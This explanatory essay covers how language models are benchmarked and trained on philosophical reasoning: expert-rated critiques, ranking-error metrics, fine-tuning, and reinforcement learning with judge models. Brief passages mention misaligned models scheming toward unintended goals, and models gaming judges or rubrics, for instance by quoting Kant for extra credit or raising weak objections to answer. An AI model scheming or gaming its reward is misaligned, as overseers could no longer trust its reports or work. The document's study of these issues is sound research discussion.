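Discussion resolved most of the large disagreements, including one between raters who held opposite views about whether the critique's conclusion was true. This is good evidence for the project's premise, but discussion did not always work. One position text argues that poverty makes nobody less free, because only active interference by other people can reduce freedom. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Four raters gave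 this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

The raters differed over how compelling the comparison is, and people's intuitions about such cases often match the conclusions they already hold. Cooper and colleagues found that disagreements about what a text meant caused much more trouble than differences in intuition. They accept that other raters might have produced a different result. All of these raters were involved in the same project, and philosophers chosen for their opposing views might well agree less.

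### Turning ratings into a score

A model that rates every critique 0.2 too high may still know which critiques are better. In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues therefore scored models mainly by how they ranked critiques of the same position. Their measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, is

(1/*N*) Σ |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| · *e*ᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all *N* pairs of critiques of one position, and *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the expert's overall ratings. The term *e*ᵢⱼ is 0 if the model puts the pair in the expert's order, 1 if it reverses the order, and ½ if it rates the two equally. The final score is the average over all positions.

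Suppose an expert rates three critiques 1.00, 0.35 and 0.00. The three pairs have gaps of 0.65, 1.00 and 0.35. A model that swaps only the top two has a loss of 0.65/3, or about 0.22. If it swaps only the bottom two, the loss is 0.35/3, or about 0.12, because confusing a mediocre critique with a useless one matters less. Reversing the whole order gives a loss of 2.00/3, or about 0.67.

On the real dataset, random ratings had a loss of 0.173 and GPT-5 had 0.080, so GPT-5 avoided a little over half of the loss from guessing. Since guessing gets half of all pairs wrong on average, a loss of 0.173 also implies that two critiques of the same position were typically only about 0.35 apart. Many positions had only bad critiques, and ranking those against each other reveals little.

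The public leaderboard now uses a different score, which the research group Epoch AI describes as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. This score is also unaffected by a constant excess of 0.2 in the model's ratings, but it is calculated across critiques of different positions. Because the experts disagree with each other, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

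### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026, is a weighted average of three benchmarks: LMCA (60%), the consistency benchmark ACCoRD (20%), and DTBench (20%), a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

DTBench deals with situations like Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both boxes. An open box contains $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected outcome when you treat the act itself as evidence. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, it recommends taking only the closed box, which has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Its rival, causal decision theory, recommends taking both because your choice can't change what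 is already in the closed box, and taking the open box as well adds $1,000.

We can calculate what each decision theory recommends, but which theory to follow is a conceptual question. DTBench separates the two. According to Epoch AI, its score is based on 407 questions with objectively correct answers. Another 130 unscored questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Random guessing gets 40% of the scored questions right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so this part of the index is no longer useful for comparing the best models. The scored questions test the more technical side of philosophy, where answer keys exist.

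The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100. An ideal model would score about 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two benchmarks, which gives a ceiling of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. If it was close to perfect on DTBench, as Fable 5 was, it averaged about 67 on the rest of the index, where the ceiling is about 89.

Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues tentatively expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but each scored lower on this index than another model from the same company. General ability and conceptual reasoning are therefore only loosely correlated among the top models, although the 2025 paper found that newer and larger models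 from the same company were usually better judges.

Stronger models have come out since August, so the figure of 73.6 probably understates what the best ones can do. They may still be worse at conceptual reasoning than at other tasks. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 27 November 2026) describes it as a relative weakness of current AI systems and argues against efforts to fix it. Cooper and colleagues want models to improve at conceptual reasoning because they hope the models will help reduce the risks of AI, but williawa holds that the weakness is much of what prevents slightly misaligned models from scheming, or secretly working towards goals their developers did not intend.

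### Whether extended reasoning helps

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that reasoning mode, which helps models so much with mathematics, brought no such benefit in judging critiques. They compared ten pairs of models that differed in whether the mode was on or whether the developer had trained the model for it. The reasoning version had a lower ranking error in six pairs, a higher one in three, and the same in one. For example, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Most of these differences were small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

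Their best guess is that developers train the reasoning mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the resulting skill does not carry over to conceptual questions. But the prompt told every model to think step by step, so the ordinary models did some reasoning too, and the experiment compared trained reasoning with prompted reasoning. The four Claude models were also limited to about 10,000 reasoning tokens.

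It is unclear whether the finding still holds. For the 2026 index, Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum effort, so there are no low-effort runs for comparison. The steady rise in scores could come from better reasoning, more knowledge, or both. Running one current model at several effort levels would take little compute and show whether the finding holds.

### What the scores leave out

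LMCA's standard is largely one person's judgement. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and the other researchers together added about 700 ratings. If Cooper tends to undervalue some kind of argument, a model will score better for undervaluing it too. LMCA could also hardly reveal a model with better judgement than the experts, because such a model would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

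A model could also do fairly well by recognising from the style who wrote a critique, because critiques by models are disproportionately weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Hiding the source from the human raters helped only partly, since they could often tell that a model had written the text.

The selection of critiques has the opposite effect. Cooper and colleagues deliberately added some critiques because the best judge models disagreed about them, and others because those models had wrongly rated them highly. This makes the dataset more useful, but it also creates some of the gap between experts and the models of 2025.

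The index also scores models only on how well they judge other people's arguments. Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing how well models write critiques. One model writes a new critique of a position text, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the existing critiques with their ratings. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add the test to the index. Even with that test, the index would cover only single objections, which are usually much shorter than a paper.

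Small choices in test design can also hide what a model can do. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) removed either the conclusion or the premises from arguments in encyclopedia articles about ethics and had the model restore the missing part. In one example, the first premise is that if only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences. The second is that refusing is not irrational, since friendship, knowledge and achievement have value of their own. The missing conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

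Kierans and colleagues graded answers by F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's claims that are correct and *R* is the share of the correct claims that the model found. A model that lists four conclusions, including the correct one, has a *P* of 0.25 and an *R* of 1, so its F1 is 0.4. The twelve models averaged between 0.39 and 0.51. Much of the reason for these low scores was that models listed too many claims, or split one correct claim into two halves that the judge model then marked as wrong. When the researchers told the models how many premises to look for, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on those questions rose from 0.52 to 0.68.

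Removing the source text barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, probably because the models already knew these famous arguments. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar argument. It also has no human baseline, so nobody knows what a good score is.

### Judging whole essays

In 2026, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised the first AI Philosophy Competition, which asks for complete essays. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October. AI had to do most of the writing, with some human guidance allowed, and each essay needed a report on how it was produced. The judges are philosophers, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. The best essays win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. The results are due at the end of January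 2027.

The competition will show what a motivated person can get out of current models, and its essays go to better qualified readers than most benchmarks use. It is less suited to measuring a model's typical work, because an entrant might generate 200 essays and submit the best three, and the entrant's taste would then account for part of the quality. The method reports should show this. They may also show whether the winners found lasting ways to improve philosophical work or just worked around defects that the next models won't have.

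Since every entry is mostly AI-generated, and the judges know it, the ranking cannot show how the essays compare with human ones. That would take a blind comparison, in which referees rate human and AI papers on similar topics without knowing which is which. The closest precedent is a test in which experts had difficulty telling Daniel Dennett's own words from a model's imitation, but a model can sound like Dennett without arguing well. A comparison of full papers would also have the problem that Cooper's group had, because referees who recognise a model's style are no longer blind. Editing all the papers into one style would help, but might remove some of what made the better ones good.

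### Should journals publish AI-written philosophy?

Without a reliable measure of quality, readers fall back on indirect signs, such as who wrote the text. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends relying on authorship in a post that the philosophy news site Daily Nous reprinted as *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. An argument is evidence for its conclusion, but readers with little time also need evidence about how good the argument is. Schwitzgebel thinks that human experts still reason better than language models, and that experts' choice of words reflects distinctions they may not be aware of. So there is more reason to take a text seriously if an expert wrote it, even if a model could have produced the same words. He concludes that journals should reject AI-written submissions.

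In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt take the opposite view. They hold that the main purpose of a philosophy journal is to spread excellent philosophy, so editors should judge a paper by its excellence. In their central example, Bob wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. The referees accept it before anyone reads the cover letter in which Bob explains how he wrote it. They expect that most people would still want the journal to publish the paper. They see particular promise in AI papers that survey a vast literature or show that two camps are talking past each other.

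The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the sleepwriting case, the referees already know that the paper is excellent, whereas Schwitzgebel is concerned with readers who do not yet know whether a paper is good. Authorship could matter a lot to those readers. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of experts' papers are good but only 3% of AI-written ones are, and that 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones make a favourable impression on a quick reading. A reader with a favourable impression should then be about 63% confident that an expert's paper is good, but only about 11% confident that an AI-written one is.

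The philosopher Dale Miller objected in the comments at Daily Nous that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that authorship then hardly matters. A pseudonymous logician replied that papers vary dramatically even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than anyone else involved. The calculation partly supports both of them. If referees accept 80% of good papers and 2% of bad ones, confidence in a published paper is about 94% if an expert wrote it and 55% if an AI did. Refereeing this strict narrows the gap considerably, but it would have to be stricter still to close it.

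Eva and colleagues propose a safeguard to raise the quality of AI submissions before they reach a referee. At least one person would have to sponsor each AI-written paper, check its citations and vouch for it, and journals would limit the number of such papers, for example to one per sponsor a year. Schwitzgebel would probably trust a sponsor less than an author. A writer has to search for the right word, but someone reading a finished text can easily accept an approximate one.

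A ban on AI-written papers would also be hard to enforce, as Eli Alshanetsky noted in the same discussion, because no public method can verify that a person wrote a text. A journal that requires human authorship has to rely on authors' promises and editors' suspicions, so reputation could start to influence a process that is supposed to be anonymous. A ban would also prevent editors from noticing if AI-written papers improved. If 30% of them were good, the same share as for experts' papers, authorship would make no difference in the calculation above.

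## Fine-tuning on philosophical writing

An obvious way to try to increase the share of good papers a model writes is to train it on good philosophy. This uses the same training step that produced the model, with the same penalty of −ln *p* for each token. For each of thousands of passages, the training program works out whether slightly increasing each adjustable number in the model would raise or lower the total penalty, then moves that number a little in the direction that lowers it.

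Adjusting every number in a large model takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer by leaving the original numbers unchanged and training a small addition to them. It replaces a large table of numbers *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide, and adjusts only *B* and *A*. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% of the numbers in *W*.

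This procedure does not distinguish good reasoning from bad. Suppose 70% of the training texts that describe a certain kind of case go on to give the right verdict, and 30% give a wrong one. If the model assigns probability *q* to the right verdict, its average penalty is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), which reaches its minimum of about 0.61 at *q* = 0.7. A model that gave the right verdict 99% of the time would have an average penalty of 1.39, so training would push it back towards the error rate of its sources. The model can also learn which kinds of text contain the mistake, so a prompt that resembles a careful author's work may produce fewer mistakes.

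Fine-tuning may change how a model writes more than it changes the positions its writing supports. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, used LoRA to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B on astronomy from before Copernicus, including works by Plato and Aristotle. The model then completed sentences about the heavens, and a judge model classified the completions. The share that explained things in old terms, such as celestial spheres, rose from about a third to two thirds, while the share that put the Earth at the centre rose only from 8% to 16%. Among completions in old terms, the Earth-centred share hardly changed, but the Sun-centred share fell from 13% to 2%. De Bernardis concludes that the change in stance was secondary. The fall in the Sun-centred share makes that a slight understatement, but a model fine-tuned on philosophy journals could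 still easily pick up their style without arguing any better.

### The Dennett model

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, describes the best-known attempt to train a model on philosophy. In 2022, they fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the work of Daniel Dennett, who wrote mainly about consciousness, free will and evolution. The training text consisted of 15 books and 269 articles, about 3 million tokens.

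Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, including whether people have free will and whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. The researchers asked the model the same questions and collected four answers to each, without picking the best ones. Participants saw all five answers together and tried to identify Dennett's, so guessing at random would succeed 20% of the time.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. On two questions, at least one of the machine's answers was chosen by more experts than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary research participants, who had to pick out the answer of "an actual human philosopher", performed close to chance.

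The five-way choice makes the model look somewhat better than a direct comparison would, because an expert could err by picking any of the four machine answers. If those four were equally convincing, and the odds of choosing one answer over another did not depend on the other options, experts who scored 51% here would pick Dennett's answer over a single machine answer about 81% of the time.

Some people who heard the results suspected the model was copying. Schwitzgebel responded in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022). A plagiarism checker found 5% overall similarity between the model's answers and the checker's comparison texts, and flagged no passage as similar to the training corpus. A direct search found only five matching strings of seven words or more, including a book title and the phrase "there is no such thing as a". One reader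 asked how much Dennett's own answers repeated his earlier work, which would have been a useful baseline.

So the model had learned to produce new sentences in Dennett's style that expressed views experts associate with him. Eva and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI can already emulate analytic philosophers in a "passable and compelling way". That fairly describes how the answers sounded, but the participants judged who had written an answer, and nobody tested whether the model could produce a sound argument that Dennett had not already made. One could test this by training a model only on texts from before a certain year, asking it to answer a later objection, and having experts rate the reply without knowing its source. Schwitzgebel himself wrote that it "by no means follows" that the model thinks like a philosopher.

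Later work has gone further with style. *Beyond Profile* (2025) trained a model on one author's essays, with multiple-choice questions about the author's ideas and exercises in rewriting sentences in the author's style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing compared human and AI imitations of well-known authors without knowing which was which. They preferred the human versions when the AI had only a prompt. After researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, they preferred the AI versions, with an odds ratio of 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.87 for writing quality. The preference reversed because fine-tuning removed telltale habits such as clichés. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning "style extraction".

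If fine-tuning removes the signs that a model wrote a text but doesn't change its arguments, good style becomes weaker evidence of good philosophy, and readers can rely less on a quick impression of a paper.

### Which texts to train on

Published papers are the easiest philosophical texts to collect, but they present results and leave out most of the work that led to them. If Gettier tried other cases before settling on the job applicants and their coins, his three-page paper does not mention them. Training data made up of such papers contains many finished counterexamples and almost no examples of a philosopher discovering that a promising counterexample fails.

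Exchanges between authors and referees show more of this, but journals rarely publish them. Footnotes sometimes record parts of them. Eva and colleagues report that a referee doubted AI could write good logic papers, because it confidently makes basic, hard-to-spot errors in proofs. They reply that AI will probably overcome this, and that their argument doesn't depend on that prediction, since it concerns only what journals should do if AI papers become excellent. These few sentences give a model an example of an objection, a prediction, and an explanation of why the argument doesn't need the prediction.

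Seminar transcripts would show objections and replies at greater length, including replies that fail and have to be withdrawn. However, speakers leave a lot unsaid because everyone in the room has read the same paper. Forum threads are plentiful and explicit, and sometimes someone in them openly changes their mind. But many threads end because people lose interest, with no sign of who was right.

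For any of these dialogues, the developer can choose which speaker's words the model learns to produce. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which trained small models on scientific argumentation, computed the loss only on the tokens the model was supposed to produce, not on the prompt. Computing the loss only on the author's replies in a referee exchange would train a model to answer objections, and computing it only on the referee's comments would train it to raise them.

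It may matter a lot whether the training text includes the reasoning that connects opposing claims. For *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (2026), Amin Amouhadi trained a model on 110 sentences asserting that an invented object is both a square and a circle. Before training, 9% of the model's answers about the object suggested a way to combine the two, such as a cylinder, which looks square from the side and round from above. Afterwards only 1% did, and the share that picked one shape rose from 4% to 31%. Amouhadi attributes this to the lack of any reasoning between the two claims. But the experiment had no comparison model trained on text with such reasoning, so the cause could also be heavy training on a few repetitive sentences.

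Carlsmith recommends another kind of text, in which someone has to extend a concept to a new case while doing something else. For instance, a doctor might wonder whether it is manipulative to tell a frightened patient a moving story about another patient's recovery. A good example would show the doctor comparing the story with a lie and with a plain statistic, working out which difference matters, and deciding what to say. Carlsmith prefers such examples to academic papers because AI systems will often have to make decisions of this kind, sometimes without being able to ask a human. People seldom write this reasoning down, so a developer would probably have to commission the examples. For a model meant to write research papers, they could only supplement training on papers.

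### Who chooses, and how much there is to choose from

Any filter for quality reflects someone's taste. Selecting papers by journal, citation count or expert ratings would favour work that the editors, citing authors or raters already admire. The problem is worst between traditions. An analytic philosopher usually wants explicit premises and counterexamples, while a phenomenologist wants a careful description of experience, and either may deny that the other's best work is philosophy. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, warns that they can reproduce a Western canon and marginalise other traditions, and recommends carefully curated, diverse training texts.

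Training on diverse traditions does not settle what the model should do when they conflict. Betz and Richardson's small models contradicted themselves after learning from simulated authors who disagreed. Labelling each text with its tradition might help, since the model could then learn several ways of doing philosophy and use the one a prompt asks for, but somebody would still have to choose the default. Carlsmith compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the question of whose values an AI should have, and leaves both open. Carlsmith also suspects that parts of philosophy, especially ethics, have no uniquely correct method. If so, even experts could not make the choice neutrally.

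Finished philosophical writing is fairly plentiful. If the 11,954 papers in Noichl's sample average 12,000 tokens, they contain about 140 million tokens, nearly fifty times as many as Dennett's works, although other models wrote some of the newest text. Records of expert reasoning that include the failed attempts are much rarer. If a philosopher needs ten hours to work through a problem and write down every step, a thousand such records would take 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work, which an AI company could easily pay for.

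Fine-tuning might need only a thousand examples. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The proposed explanation is that the model had already acquired the ability from the proofs, code and arguments in its original training text, and the examples only brought it out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) also suggests that models already have abilities that training can bring out. It found that three models trained on their own moral labels did slightly better than versions trained on human annotations. But both results come from tests with an answer key, and in the second case the key consists of people's ordinary moral judgements. It is unclear whether the original training text contains enough good philosophical reasoning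 for a thousand examples to bring out.

### Training on arguments

Recent experiments have trained models on arguments, though mostly to analyse them. In *AMELIA*, Savingy and Yun (2025) combined 19 datasets and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on eight tasks such as detecting fallacies and telling claims from premises. None of the tasks required the model to write an argument. Fine-tuning raised its score for judging the quality of arguments to 70%, from 32% with a few examples in the prompt. Training on one task could make a model worse at another. A model trained only to tell whether a sentence was for or against something fell from 74% to 51% at telling claims from premises, but a model trained on all eight tasks together avoided such losses.

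*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) trained models to reconstruct arguments, which generally improved their later performance on other argument tasks, including ones about argument quality and legal reasoning. This is encouraging because philosophers also reconstruct arguments before they criticise a text, and the skill seems to have carried over to tasks with a different format.

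The results for producing reasoning are less favourable. According to *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, fine-tuning taught models of one and three billion parameters to structure their answers properly but tended to produce "reasoning mimicry", meaning well-formed but shallow chains of steps that do not generalise. Larger models may be less prone to this. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis, "moral ventriloquism", that training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it. Some of the models it tested gave sophisticated justifications for choices that reflected much cruder moral thinking.

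### Can a model outdo the people it imitates?

There is a simple argument that a model fine-tuned on philosophers' writing cannot judge cases better than the best of those philosophers. If three philosophers judge a type of case correctly 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, a perfect imitation of their combined writing is correct 70% of the time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a model that reproduces the average of its sources cannot do better than the best of them, as long as every source is equally likely to address every question.

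They also show that developers can get around this by lowering the model's "temperature" τ. Sampling at temperature τ replaces each probability *p* with *p*^(1/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1/4, if 70% of the sources give a verdict, the model gives it 97% of the time. The model then acts much like a majority vote, which cancels out individual mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a very low temperature, the first two models played at about 1500. The third did not surpass its sources, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

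A majority vote raises the error rate when most people share a mistake. If 60% of the sources give the wrong verdict, the same temperature raises the error rate to about 84%. Philosophers share mistakes, as do people in general. About 60% wrongly conclude that Mary has an ace in the card problem.

Models also have the advantage of breadth. Murray Shanahan writes in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) that every current language model encodes a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature, from every school and age. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways breadth can help, apart from voting. A model can learn from each writer mainly about the topics that writer knows best, which works if people write more about what they understand. It can also combine pieces of knowledge that no single writer had together. In philosophy,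 the first can help a model report what Kant said about lying but not decide whether he was right, because specialists disagree about that. The second is more promising, because an objection familiar in the philosophy of probability might refute an argument in aesthetics whose defenders have never heard of it.

Another reply is that people can generate many samples and keep the best. If one essay in 100 is good, a batch of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one, but finding it is harder. A referee who accepts 80% of good essays and 2% of bad ones would accept, on average, 1.6 good essays and 4 bad ones from the batch, so only about 29% of the accepted essays would be good. Training the model on the accepted essays would still raise its share of good ones, but it would also teach the model to write the kinds of bad essay the referee tends to accept.

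Imitation can also be the first stage of training. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat one of the best players in the world. *Continually self-improving AI* argues that no later training can bring out an ability that a model never acquired from its original training text. Even if that is right, a model might combine familiar steps into a new argument. The rules of Go determine who has won, and Lean can check a proof, but the score for a philosophical essay would have to come from human readers or from a judge model, perhaps one fine-tuned on expert ratings.

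## Reinforcement learning when no answer can be checked

Reinforcement learning follows the same procedure whether the score comes from a proof checker or a panel of philosophers. But a proof checker gives a high score only to a valid proof, while philosophers or a judge model give one to any answer they approve of. Where what they approve of differs from what is good, training will push the model toward what they approve of.

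### One training step

Suppose the question is whether anything that happens after your death can harm you. The model writes four reasoning threads, each a sequence of steps that leads to a conclusion, and a judge scores them from 0 to 1. The training program then subtracts the group's average from each score:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + ... + *r*ₙ)/*n*

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of thread *i* and *n* is the number of threads. Researchers call *A*ᵢ the advantage. To keep the numbers simple, assume that the model could write only these four threads, that they were equally likely at first, and that one training step multiplies each probability by e^*A* and rescales the results to add up to 1:

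| Thread | Score | Advantage | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the case to a betrayal that the victim never discovers, then asks when the harm to a dead person would occur | 0.9 | +0.4 | 35.9% |
| Makes the same comparison but ignores the question of timing | 0.6 | +0.1 | 26.6% |
| Lists what various philosophers have said | 0.3 | −0.2 | 19.7% |
| Assumes that only felt harm is harm, and concludes that nothing can harm the dead | 0.2 | −0.3 | 17.8% |

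Ten such steps would raise the probability of the best thread to about 95%.

A real model can write far more than four threads, so the program cannot set their probabilities one by one. Instead, it adjusts the model's parameters to increase the sum of *A*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the whole thread. Fine-tuning does much the same, but with every weight *A*ᵢ equal to 1. In reinforcement learning, a below-average thread has a negative weight, so training makes the model less likely to write it.

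Subtracting each question's average score corrects for differences in difficulty. If every thread on a hard question scores between 0.1 and 0.3, the one with 0.3 still counts as good. If all the threads get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

Many developers also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, known as GRPO. With two threads, the division makes scores of 0.51 and 0.49 count as much as 1 and 0. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) leaves it out because it gives too much weight to questions on which the scores barely differ. This seems wise in philosophy, where a difference of 0.02 between two essays is probably noise.

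GRPO also limits how much one training step can change the model. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used to train their judges, raising the probability of a token in a good thread stops improving the training objective once that probability has risen by 30%, for example from 0.10 to 0.13. Developers can add a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the average of ln(*p*new/*p*old) over the text that the new model writes.

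Reinforcement learning works well with verifiable rewards because the model can hardly get a high score without a right answer. A judge of philosophy, however, makes mistakes. Random mistakes cancel out over many threads and only slow training down, but systematic ones add up. If a judge gives an extra 0.1 to any thread that quotes Kant, those threads have a higher advantage at every step, and the model will quote Kant more and more.

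### What can replace an answer key

The simplest substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model applies to each thread. LMCA's seven ratings could serve as one. A rubric directs the judge's attention to things that matter, but a writer can often satisfy it with little effort. For example, if the rubric gives credit for answering an objection, the writer can raise a weak one and answer that.

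Developers can also train a reward model on expert ratings. The expert's rating gives the judge something definite to predict, even though the philosophical question still has no known answer. Liu and colleagues trained judges this way by reinforcement learning, with ratings from a larger model instead of an expert. A judge that predicts *ŝ* on a scale from 0 to 9, when the right rating is *s*, receives a reward of 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²/81. Predicting 7 when the rating is 4 gives a reward of 0.89. *J1* likewise recasts judging tasks to have verifiable rewards, and its 32-billion-parameter judge outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks.

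Another possible reward is agreement with a reference text. For the question about death, the reference might be a paper arguing that posthumous events harm people during their lives. A thread that reaches the same position by similar steps would score well, but one with a better solution would score badly. This reward could teach a model to explain existing views, but it would discourage the original arguments that research needs.

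A program could also reward consistency across questions, but a dogmatist whose false beliefs fit together would get full marks.

A thread could also be scored by how well it survives criticism. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues developed an early version of this in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*. Their algorithm, ArgRank, scores the parties in a debate, and they trained a model, DebateGPT, on simulated debates to score well. They also describe the strength of a set of arguments as the amount of computational "firepower" it can withstand. In some formal systems, a program can search exhaustively for counterexamples, and finding none proves the claim. Bricman and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive search is not feasible for arguments in ordinary language, where surviving a limited attack is much weaker evidence.

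The attacks also have to be valid. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), one instance of a model gives a counterexample to a simple definition of a concept such as "friend", another repairs the definition, and the cycle repeats. Five human experts and Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, judged many of the counterexamples invalid. A reward that counted every counterexample as a success, valid or not, would punish good definitions and favor those too vague to have clear counterexamples.

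Some questions about arguments have answers that can be checked. "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies" is a reasonable inference until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Given explicit rules, exceptions and priorities, a program can work out which conclusions stand. *ArgGYM* (2026) trained a model on formal problems of this kind, with a reward of 1 for a completely correct answer and partial credit on some tasks. The model's success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. It also improved on tests in ordinary language that state their rules and priorities explicitly. But it scored 2 points lower than before training on 440 yes/no questions about similar reasoning from another benchmark, LogicBench. Philosophers seldom have explicit priorities to work with. When a promise conflicts with someone's welfare, for example, the dispute is usually about which takes priority.

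### Scoring steps or scoring the conclusion

In mathematics, developers can score a thread by its final answer alone. Every token in the thread then gets the same advantage, including those in a mistaken step that didn't make the answer wrong. This misplaced credit tends to average out over many threads, because mistaken steps usually lead to wrong answers.

A philosophical conclusion is much weaker evidence of good reasoning. Half of a model's threads on free will might conclude that we have it, for reasons that range from excellent to worthless. Rewarding that conclusion would mostly teach the model to hold the developer's view. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained only on final decisions tended to make brittle judgements.

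Scoring each step shows where the model went wrong, and a judge can check one inference more easily than a whole essay. But someone has to decide how to combine the scores. Adding them up rewards padding an argument with trivial truths. Averaging them means one fatal mistake in ten steps lowers the score by only a tenth. Using the lowest score avoids both problems, but then wrongly rejecting a single step is enough to fail the whole argument. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of good steps, it will fail about 39% of perfect 50-step arguments. A judge that looks at steps separately will also miss a term whose meaning changes between page 3 and page 18.

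Giving the whole argument one score seems the best compromise for now. The judge can ignore which side a thread takes and still mark it down severely for a fatal step. The score doesn't directly identify that step, so the model needs more threads to learn to avoid such mistakes.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 experiment by the project behind LMCA that tested whether expert ratings can make a model a better judge of philosophical arguments. Models taking the LMCA test normally reason in writing before they rate a critique. Teaching them to reason better by imitation would require examples of expert reasoning, which take much longer to produce than ratings. The researchers therefore asked Qwen 3.6-27B for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning.

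They did not use the digit itself. The model gives a probability to each of the ten digits before it writes one, and the researchers took the average:

rating = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*), for *k* from 0 to 9

If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 2 a probability of 0.2, the rating is 5.5. This method gives the same result every time, whereas ratings based on written reasoning vary between attempts.

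In a small test, reasoning reduced Qwen's weighted pairwise ranking error only slightly, from 0.108 to 0.100. It reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge, by almost a quarter, from 0.065 to 0.050. This suggests that reasoning helps strong models judge arguments. The result does not contradict what Cooper and colleagues found in 2025, because they compared two ways of reasoning and did not test models without reasoning.

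For training, the researchers used LoRA with a rank of 16, as in the earlier example of the method. The target for each critique was a bell curve over the digits, centred on the expert's rating *μ*:

*t*(*k*) ∝ exp(−(*k* − *μ*)²/2*σ*²), with the penalty −Σ *t*(*k*) ln *p*(*k*)

With *μ* = 6 and *σ* = 1, values chosen here for illustration, the target puts about 40% on 6, 24% each on 5 and 7, and 5% each on 4 and 8. A simpler penalty, based only on the distance between the average and the expert's rating, would let a model match a rating in the middle of the scale by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The bell curve also allows for the experts' uncertainty, because it penalises a near miss much less than a large one.

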